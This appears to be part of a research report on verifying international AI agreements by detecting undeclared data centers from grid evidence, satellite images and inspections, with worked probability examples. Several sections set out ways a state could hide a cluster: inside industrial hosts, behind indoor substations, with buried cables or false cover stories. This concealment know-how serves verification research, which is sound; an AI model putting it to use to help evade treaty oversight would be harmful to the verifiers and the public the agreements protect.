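Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites could hide the 20,000-chip cluster from the training example behind their own demand. The cluster would draw about 32 MW. Parshall assumes that a hidden load would go unnoticed only if it stayed below a fifth of the host's average demand, so the host would have to average at least 150 MW or so. The sites that do are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills, metal smelters, semiconductor factories and chlorine plants. The estimate is based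 on named facilities and industry statistics. It leaves out data centers and cryptocurrency mines because an agreement would require their owners to declare them.

About half of the fifty sites get most of their power from their own plants. Such a site could free up 32 MW by making less of its product or by selling less electricity to the grid. In the United States, either change would appear in official records, because grid operators meter the electricity that sites sell and power plants report their output monthly. A foreign verifier would need access to those records and a reason to trust them.

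The one-fifth limit is an assumption, and Parshall's own test shows it isn't a sharp boundary. The test used records from 804 electricity meters at 14 sites, most of them campuses. Parshall added a constant hidden load to each record and flagged any meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20 percent and stayed that high for six months. When the hidden load was between 20 and 100 percent of the host's demand, the test still missed 17 to 26 percent of cases. In some small groups of meters, where the host used three to five times as much as the hidden load, it missed 55 to 75 percent. It also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when there was no hidden load.

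Some misses happened because the host's own consumption fell from one year to the next. In others, the constant hidden load added a smaller percentage to the host's busiest months, which interrupted the six-month run. A real smelter might be easier to check than these results suggest, since it runs at a nearly constant load. A steel mill with electric furnaces would probably be harder. The data included only six industrial meters, too few to settle this.

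The number of possible hosts depends heavily on the assumed share of a host's demand that an observer could notice. If that share were a tenth, a 30 MW data center would need a host averaging at least 300 MW. If it were two fifths, a host averaging 75 MW would be enough, so more sites would qualify.

The one-fifth rule also requires meter readings. A verifier who has only satellite images and transmission plans can't see consumption rise by 20 or even 50 percent if the existing equipment can supply the increase. The connection's spare capacity determines how much added load this verifier could miss. Suppose a plant has an average demand of 150 MW and a peak of 180 MW, and its connection has a firm capacity of 250 MW. The connection could supply another 70 MW, more than twice what the one-fifth rule allows, without any new lines or transformers. If the plant closed, all 250 MW would be available.

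Other countries may have larger hosts. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 13.5 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 770 MW on average. A fifth of that is 154 MW, enough for almost 100,000 H100s. China makes more than half of the world's aluminum and has several smelters at least this large, so Parshall's American figures should not be applied there.

Using a host requires little spending on equipment, but the owner has to find a suitable one and involve its managers and electricians. The physical traces are also small. Parshall estimates that a 20,000-chip cluster needs about 4,000 square meters for the computers and 1,000 for cooling, less than a soccer field in total. Each of the seven cooling towers that Epoch AI studied at Google's Omaha building can remove about 30 MW of heat. One more tower of that size would be very hard to notice at a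 refinery that already has a dozen. A new semiconductor factory may be the best cover because, like a data center, it is a large windowless building with a lot of cooling equipment.

Inspectors who visited one host site every two weeks could cover all fifty in the United States within two years. For loads of about 30 MW, a list of large industrial sites may therefore be more useful than a search for new substations. The list would be much less useful if an owner spread the computing over hundreds of smaller sites.

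### Substations in buildings and cables underground

Gas-insulated switchgear, the compact equipment described earlier, can have live parts centimeters apart instead of meters, so a substation's switching equipment can fit in a modest building. The transformers can also go inside, or stand against an outside wall, where they are easier to cool.

From above, such a station looks like a warehouse or workshop. An analyst can't count the transformers or judge the voltage from the spacing of the busbars, which are the two most useful measurements in an outdoor yard. If overhead lines run to the building, they reveal its purpose and roughly indicate its voltage, but the capacity remains very uncertain because it depends so much on the type of wire.

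Indoor substations are too common in some countries to be suspicious. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside rectangular buildings, with cables still coming out of them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that owners in the Gulf put equipment indoors mainly to control its temperature, and sometimes to reduce noise. Dust and salt are probably another reason, since both can make outdoor insulators fail. Land is expensive in large cities everywhere, so a compact indoor station there may save more on land than its switchgear adds to the price.

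Burying the line removes the last visible sign of the connection. The usual objection is that high-voltage cables work only over limited distances. A cable's conductor and its metal outer layer are very close together, so the cable stores much more energy in its electric field than an overhead line does. The supply has to charge and discharge it in every cycle of the alternating current, which uses up part of the cable's capacity. The reactive power this takes is

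Q = 2π × f × C × V² × L

Here f is the grid frequency, C is the capacitance per kilometer, V is the voltage and L is the length. A typical 230 kV cable has a capacitance of about 0.2 microfarads per kilometer, so at 60 hertz it needs 4 MVA of reactive power for every kilometer. If the cable can carry S in total and its supply comes from one end, the useful power it can deliver is at most

P = √(S² − Q²)

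An alternating-current cable with a capacity of 500 MVA loses almost none of that capacity over 5 kilometers. Over 50 kilometers it can deliver 458 MW. At 125 kilometers, charging the cable uses all of its capacity. The limit is shorter at higher voltages, about 50 kilometers for a 500 kV cable that can carry 1,000 MVA. Owners can extend these distances by installing reactors along the route. Direct current avoids the problem, which is why Germany can put most of the 700-kilometer SuedLink line underground. However, a direct-current line requires a large converter station at each end.

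Many data centers are within a few kilometers of a suitable line, so the length limit would seldom stop an owner from burying the connection. Heat is more of a constraint, because soil removes it more slowly than moving air does. It could take three buried cables of 500 MVA each to match one of the strong overhead circuits in Culpeper County.

Underground lines usually cost several times as much as overhead ones, and sometimes more than ten times as much. Meta's two 500 kV lines to Smalling cost about $9 million per mile each, including the new switchyard. At ten times that price, two underground cables, each three miles long, would cost $540 million, or only about 1.4 percent of the cost of a data center with 1 GW of IT power.

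A buried cable still leaves some evidence. During construction, the trench is visible for weeks or months, and it may appear as a pale line even in free satellite images with 10-meter resolution. Crops soon cover it, but in a forest the owner has to keep the route clear of trees. A small fenced compound with a tower and cable terminations stands where the cable meets an overhead line. The transformers have to arrive by road, rail or water, and a large one weighs well over 100 tonnes. A verifier who starts looking a year after the work is finished will have missed the open trench and the transformer deliveries, unless a satellite happened to record them.

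A rectangular building with a white roof stands northwest of the 100 MW data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation identifies it as a power station belonging to the local electricity company. It was already there in May 2024, five months before the owner announced the data center. An analyst looking for a gray yard with steel gantries would have missed it. Even an analyst who knew what the building was could not have told from its roof how much power it handled or whether the data center would use it.

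Analysts can estimate a site's power without measuring its substation, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's Horinger campus. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus at 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, rising to 351 MW in early 2028. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, total demand in August 2026 would be about 200 to 240 MW. Epoch AI based its estimates mainly on the cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available to Huawei.

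The cooling towers also helped show when the buildings were running. Moving fans leave colored smears in some satellite images because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI used these smears to judge that the first building was running in June 2025 and a second in May 2026. In March 2026, it had seen water vapor above the first building's towers but none above the second's, where a crane was still at work. Epoch AI did not count one zone of the campus because it has too little cooling for AI chips.

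These methods work because a data center has to get rid of its heat even when all its electrical equipment is hidden. But Huawei had announced the Horinger campus, so Epoch AI knew where to look. Hiding the substation and cables makes an unknown site harder to find, but it matters much less once a verifier has found the site.

### Works with a false explanation

A state that can't hide a substation may be able to lie about its purpose, for example by saying that a new 230 kV yard serves a steel mill, a growing town or an ordinary cloud data center. All the physical evidence would remain, but the lie could work because a verifier with thousands of substations to check would set aside the ones that seem to have an innocent explanation.

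Vague explanations for new transmission lines are already normal. Entergy justified a line for Meta's campus by citing reliability and regional growth, and utilities often keep customers' names confidential. A false entry in a transmission plan would therefore look much like many honest ones, and would take almost no effort to write.

A verifier can check whether the stated customer needs that much power, but this catches only large exaggerations. Suppose a state says that a new substation with 300 MW of capacity serves a smelter producing 100,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. At 13.5 megawatt-hours a tonne, the smelter would draw 154 MW on average. The substation has almost twice that capacity, and the excess could supply a large data center. But Dominion Energy planned a substation in Loudoun County with a similar margin, for redundancy and growth. A mismatch of two to one is therefore not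 enough to show that an explanation is false, though a mismatch of five to one would be harder to explain.

The site itself is usually better evidence. A smelter receives ore by the trainload and ships out metal, while a data center receives very little after its equipment is installed. The Federation uses a similar test to separate data centers from warehouses, which have little around their edges except trucks and loading bays. Rows of cooling units and backup generators next to a supposed factory would be a strong reason to inspect it. If a substation supposedly serves a town, an analyst can check whether its lines go there.

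These checks are much less useful when the explanation is partly true. A real factory with a data center in one of its buildings has the right deliveries, the right products and a believable power demand. A declared data center is even better cover, because undeclared computers need the same kind of building, cooling and power supply as the declared ones. Data centers in Virginia peak at less than half of their contracted capacity, so a large unused margin at a declared site would look normal. Parshall leaves hidden computers inside declared sites to future work. Finding them would depend on inspections and power meters inside the site, since the grid equipment outside could be exactly as declared.

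A false explanation also has to be consistent with other records, so the utility's planners, the construction firms, the equipment suppliers and the supposed customer must all give the same account for years. The Soviet government controlled nearly everything published about the Urals grid, but the CIA still found enough inconsistencies to work out which lines served the nuclear plants. A verifier today would have more records to compare, but the state may have learned to fill its public databases with convincing false entries.

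### How the conditions compare at different sizes

Existing connections are the biggest obstacle to detecting small loads, because many industrial sites have tens of megawatts to spare but few have hundreds. As the load grows, the owner needs a dedicated substation, which can go indoors, and then new transmission lines, which are difficult to bury over long distances. At 1 GW, the grid equipment or the site's power plant will almost certainly be visible, and the main way to escape attention is to give a false explanation of its purpose.

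The table ranks the four conditions by how much each is likely to weaken the evidence from grid works, starting with the most serious. The ranking is for a verifier who has satellite images and public records but no meter readings.

| Load | Conditions, most serious first | What would probably remain visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Existing connection; indoor or buried equipment; false explanation; on-site generation | Cooling units and generators that could belong to a hospital or small factory |
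| 30 MW | Existing connection; indoor or buried equipment; false explanation; on-site generation | About 5,000 square meters of computers and cooling; easy to miss inside a refinery or chip factory |
| 100 MW | False explanation; indoor or buried equipment; existing connection; on-site generation | Large building with rows of cooling equipment; a substation building, or at least three turbines and a gas pipeline |
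| 300 MW | False explanation; indoor or buried equipment; on-site generation; existing connection | Several large buildings; high-voltage lines nearby, or about nine turbines plus spares |
| 1 GW | False explanation; on-site generation; indoor or buried equipment; existing connection | A campus with extensive cooling; new transmission lines, or about 28 turbines plus spares |

The order in each row is a judgement, as is the range of 10 to 50 MW given at the start for the weakest evidence. None of the sources measured how often analysts miss a site of a given size. The turbine counts at Colossus and Abilene, the permits for GW Ranch, and the white-roofed building at Ajman are direct evidence. Parshall's fifty industrial sites are an estimate, and the one-fifth limit behind them is an assumption that did only moderately well in a test on campus meters. The turbine numbers in the table assume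 36 MW each, as at Abilene, and the cable limits are calculated from typical values. Epoch AI's view that off-grid sites will eventually connect is a forecast about companies, and there is no comparable record for governments that want to keep a data center secret.

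## Judging what a suspicious substation proves

An unexplained substation is a good reason to ask a state questions, but it rarely proves anything by itself. Large countries build hundreds of high-voltage substations a year for ordinary customers, and undeclared data centers are probably rare, so even an accurate search will turn up more false alarms than real cases. A second check can greatly raise the odds that a flagged site is an undeclared data center, as long as it doesn't wrongly flag the same sites as the first.

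### Who else builds similar grid works

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the electricity customers with demand as steady as a data center's. It also cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The table covers these and other common users.

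| User | Resemblance to a data center | What usually sets the site apart |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter or chlorine plant | Dedicated substation with a large, nearly constant load | Rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current; regular deliveries of raw material |
| Steel mill with electric furnaces | Several large transformers on a high-voltage line | Scrap piles, slag heaps, cranes |
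| Mine | New line to a remote site | Pit or shaft, conveyors, waste ponds |
| Hydrogen plant | Dedicated substation, sometimes for hundreds of megawatts | Rectifiers, gas tanks, compressors or a pipeline |
| Electric railway | Small dedicated substation | Tracks beside the yard, with wires leading to them |
| Wind or solar farm | New substation and line in open country | Cables from turbines or panels |
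| Chip factory | Large windowless buildings with a lot of cooling | Gas tanks, water treatment, parking for many workers |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Buildings full of computers | Often sheds or containers with fans, and few backup generators |
| Ordinary cloud data center | Nearly everything | Often nothing visible from outside |

A verifier with a sharp image can easily rule out railways, mines, and wind and solar farms, but cryptocurrency mines and cloud data centers are much harder to rule out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellite images can separate AI data centers from others, and cite an estimate that AI used less than a fifth of all data center power at the time. That share has probably grown since, but a building that proves to be a data center may still be a lawful one.

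China's electricity statistics give a rough idea of how many new substations a verifier might face. In the early 2020s, the country added around 250,000 MVA of transformer capacity a year at 220 kV and above. If a typical new substation had 600 MVA, that would be a little over 400 substations a year. The real number could be quite different, because some of the capacity went into existing substations and new ones vary greatly in size. Substations at 110 kV, which can supply tens of megawatts, would add many more.

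### How many suspects are real

Suppose that a country builds 400 large substations in a year and that 2 of them serve undeclared data centers. The verifier's first screen flags any substation that seems to have a single industrial customer and that the transmission plan doesn't explain. For illustration, assume that it flags 90 percent of the substations serving undeclared data centers and 10 percent of the rest:

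2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real

398 × 0.1 = 39.8 innocent

The verifier has flagged about 42 substations, of which about 4 percent (1.8 / 41.6) supply large undeclared data centers. The screen correctly classifies 90 percent of substations that supply such a data center and 90 percent of those that don't, but almost all the substations it flags are false positives because the second kind is far more common.

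The second check could be a sharp image of the buildings that each substation serves. Epoch AI treats cooling equipment and backup generators, along with substations, as the features that distinguish AI data centers from above. If this check passes 90 percent of the real suspects and 5 percent of the innocent ones, the numbers become:

1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 real

39.8 × 0.05 = 1.99 innocent

About 45 percent of the remaining suspects are now real. The same result follows from multiplying the starting odds by each check's likelihood ratio, which is the share of real sites that pass divided by the share of innocent sites that pass:

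(2 / 398) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.05) = 0.81

Odds of 0.81 to 1 are the same as a probability of 45 percent. Odds are convenient because a verifier can include a third check by multiplying again.

The checks add certainty, but each one also discards some real sites. An undeclared data center has an 81 percent chance of passing both checks, and the chance that the two data centers in the example both pass them is only 66 percent.

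The result also depends heavily on the number of undeclared data centers, which the verifier doesn't know:

| Undeclared data centers among 400 new substations | Average number of suspects after both checks | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 45% |
| 10 | 10.1 | 81% |

A fully compliant country would still produce about two suspicious substations a year. A verifier who finds two should investigate both, but has no reason yet to think that the country is cheating.

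The first search under an agreement would be harder than the later ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can track every new chip, the verifier needs to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement begins. But data centers that exist by then already have finished substations. If the verifier has to go back through five years of construction, it has 2,000 substations to check. With the same two undeclared data centers to find, the two checks would leave about 12 suspect substations, and only 14 percent of those would serve an undeclared data center.

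### When both checks make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that innocent sites flagged by the first screen are no more likely than other innocent sites to be flagged by the second check. This is probably too optimistic. The first screen may flag a chip factory because it has a single-customer substation, and the second may flag it too because it looks much like a data center. Both would probably rule out a railway substation.

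In the worst case, the second check still passes 5 percent of the 398 innocent substations, or about 20, but all 20 are among the 40 that the first screen already flagged. The verifier ends up with 1.62 real suspects and 19.9 innocent ones, so only 7.5 percent are real instead of 45 percent, even though each check is as accurate as before when tested by itself.

For this reason, a verifier should measure the second check's error rate on sites that the first screen has flagged. Testing it on randomly chosen substations would make it look more accurate than it is, because most of them would be easy to dismiss. Declared chip factories, cryptocurrency mines and cloud data centers would make a much more useful test set.

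Different checks can also miss the same data center, especially if the owner is trying to hide it. For example, an owner who puts the computers inside a real factory could fool both someone studying the grid connection and someone studying the buildings. Suppose a verifier follows up on any site that either of two methods flags, and each method misses 10 percent of undeclared data centers. If the misses are independent, both methods will miss only 1 percent of them. If every disguise that defeats one method also defeats the other, both will miss 10 percent.

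A different kind of evidence, such as chip sales records or a tip from a construction worker, is therefore often a more useful check than another photograph. A chip factory can look like a data center from above, so a second photograph could lead to the same mistake as the first. Sales records and tips can also be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

### How small a data center images can reveal

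The best-known estimate is that satellite images can reveal data centers larger than about 10 MW, which is roughly the size at which a customer starts to need its own grid works. The evidence for this estimate is thin and comes from the *Data Center Classifier*, a 2025 project by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

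The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. A perfect score above 10 MW is also weak evidence of reliability unless the sample was large. If it contained 20 such sites, for example, a classifier that misses one in eight would still have about a 7 percent chance of finding them all. A verifier also needs to know how often the classifier flags facilities that aren't data centers. If it flagged one in ten factories, a national search would produce an unmanageable number of suspects.

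Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also give a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and they look out of place on the small building that a 10 MW cluster needs. A 1 MW data center, by contrast, can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

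All of this applies to data centers that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. At roughly 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, these sites would need 10 to 100 MW of IT power. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, and they say concealment needs more study. Their conclusion fits the earlier estimate that grid evidence is weakest for loads of about 10 to 50 MW.

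Chip records also give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of about 20.2 million AI chips, researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would then have about a million chips, if one owner had all of them in one place. That limit is far too high to rule out a 100,000-chip site, but better chip tracking could lower it.

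An owner can also stay below the limit by dividing the chips among many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers, with 5,000 chips in each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart consider this too little power to help a verifier find the site. They expect this kind of distributed training to become practical. Even if it cost 30 percent more than training in one place, a government could probably afford it.

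Grid evidence becomes weaker every year as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 100 MW today would need only about 24 MW with the chips sold three years from now. If an agreement set a fixed computing limit, grid evidence would gradually stop being useful for checking compliance, unless other measures kept newer chips away from the owner.

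### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are, or how much power they draw.

The Federation agrees that images can't show the chips, but says they can still provide independent evidence of construction and a broad estimate of a site's capacity. In its example, Epoch AI's calculations of Colossus's capacity ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The Federation also suggests that images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

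Both positions can be right because they address different tasks. If an agreement limits a declared site to 100,000 chips, an estimate that could be off by a factor of two is nearly useless for checking compliance. The same estimate is good enough for a verifier looking for undeclared sites, who needs only to establish that a large data center exists where the state reported none. The Federation's reply is weaker on how to find such a site, since it describes automated detection of data centers as mostly conceptual so far. New grid construction can show analysts where to look, but nobody has yet shown publicly that this method works across a whole country.

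### How verification proposals use grid evidence

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements all include satellite images or power use, but differ in how much they rely on this evidence.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are the most hopeful. Remote sensing and energy monitoring are two of their ten methods, and a verifier could use both without the state's permission. Energy monitoring could rely on grid data obtained by spying or on devices that measure grid activity. The verifier would then estimate from a site's energy use how much computing it could have done. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and note that an owner could put the data center inside a power plant, where its demand might never cross the utility's lines.

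To address these weaknesses, they propose combining several imperfect methods so that each can catch what the others miss. This works only if no single disguise can defeat them all.

Scher and Thiergart include power grid analysis among the methods intelligence agencies could use, but they would rather track chips than search for data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that an agreement would cover, while hundreds of data centers are larger than 10 MW. A government could also power a hidden site without the grid. They point out that the American navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They still recommend monitoring data center construction, because a verifier may not know where all the existing chips are.

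*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. It mainly relies on six proposed layers of verification, which are largely independent and use features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and people who might reveal a violation. But evading images and inspections can expose the state in other ways. Building underwater, for instance, may require one of the few companies with experience of it, and building underground would probably cost more and involve more people who could reveal the secret.

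A suspicious substation can help a verifier find people who know about an undeclared cluster. Baker and colleagues list construction crews, equipment suppliers and energy suppliers among those likely to know. Once a verifier has found a substation, they can more easily work out which engineers designed the connection and which company delivered the transformers. The verifier could learn more from interviewing those people than from another year of images, although a state might allow only carefully chosen employees to talk.

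### From a suspicion to an inspection

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence with increasingly burdensome steps. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the site, and then asks for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could impose a partial penalty or demand that the state pause some of its computing clusters.

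Before contacting the state, a verifier should trace the lines to a customer, check that the site is undeclared, and estimate its maximum load. A site whose maximum load is too small for a prohibited cluster can wait.

The verifier should first ask questions whose answers it can check, such as who the customer is, how much power its contract allows, what the site produces, and how much electricity it used each hour over the past year. Asking only whether the site is a data center invites a simple denial. A town's demand should rise and fall each day, and a steel furnace's demand should jump as the furnace starts and stops. Steady demand would rule out both, but it would fit a smelter as well as a data center. The state could also invent the readings, so the verifier should compare them with deliveries, cooling equipment and activity visible in images.

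Asking also warns the owner. Workers could truck the chips out within days or weeks, but dismantling the transformers and cooling equipment would take much longer. A verifier should therefore order new images before sending the question and keep ordering them until the matter is settled. A sudden line of trucks after an inquiry would be worth investigating, even if inspectors later found the hall empty.

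Whether to inspect depends on the cost of a mistaken visit as well as the probability that the site is real. In simple terms, an inspection is worthwhile if

probability that the site is real > cost of an inspection / value of finding a violation

If finding an undeclared data center is worth 20 times the cost of an inspection, a site is worth inspecting when the probability that it is one exceeds 5 percent. In the example, a suspect that has passed only the first screen is just below this threshold, at 4 percent, and one that has passed both checks is far above it, at 45 percent. Even in the worst case of shared mistakes between the checks, the probability is 7.5 percent, which is high enough to justify a visit but far too low to support a public accusation.

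The number of inspectors matters too. One team that visits one new site every two weeks would need more than a year and a half to cover the 42 suspects from the first screen. It would need less than two months to visit the three or four left after the second check.

The state's willingness to accept visits may be a tighter limit. During the nuclear test ban negotiations of the early 1960s, seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some suspicious events on Soviet territory. By 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering at most three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, notes that neither came from a technical expert. The Soviet side also worried about spying. The treaty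 signed that year left out underground tests.

A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of a suspected violation, but Baker and colleagues note that no member had done so when they wrote. If the first inspection under an AI agreement would cause a diplomatic crisis, a verifier might hesitate to request it even with strong evidence. Routine visits each year to a few randomly chosen substations and their customers could make an inspection seem less like an accusation. The visits would also provide measured error rates to replace those assumed in the example.

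### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds no suspicious grid works is strong evidence against a very large undeclared data center, but weak evidence against a smaller one. Suppose that a verifier starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a region contains an undeclared 300 MW site, and that such a site would leave recognizable grid works 90 percent of the time. If every suspicious substation turns out to have an ordinary explanation, the probability falls to

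(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1 percent

If a 30 MW site would leave recognizable works 30 percent of the time, finding none lowers the suspicion only from 10 to 7 percent. These detection rates are invented, but a smaller load is easier to hide.

The result applies only to the places and dates covered by clear images. A data center built before the search period would have an old substation, which a comparison of recent images would not flag. Analysts are most likely to spot a site during construction, when it changes most visibly, so several searches a year are more informative than one every few years.

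A missing grid connection also doesn't rule out computers that run on their own power plant. An underwater data center could have a grid connection in an unexpected place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed would need 150 to 200 MW, which a submarine cable could easily deliver. The only sign on land might be a coastal substation with no large building nearby, and an offshore wind farm's substation could look much the same. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones, mainly because the hardware needs constant repairs during large training runs. The ships that can lay such cables are also few enough to track.

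A site's absence from public databases isn't reassuring either. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports, rumors or existing lists. Epoch AI usually starts with such sources, so it would tend to miss a facility that nobody has written about.

A verifier who finds nothing should report the limits of the search along with the result. Reporting "no undeclared data centers" would overstate the result. A defensible statement might be that, in 95 percent of the area searched, clear images from the past two years showed no unexplained grid works large enough for a 100 MW site.
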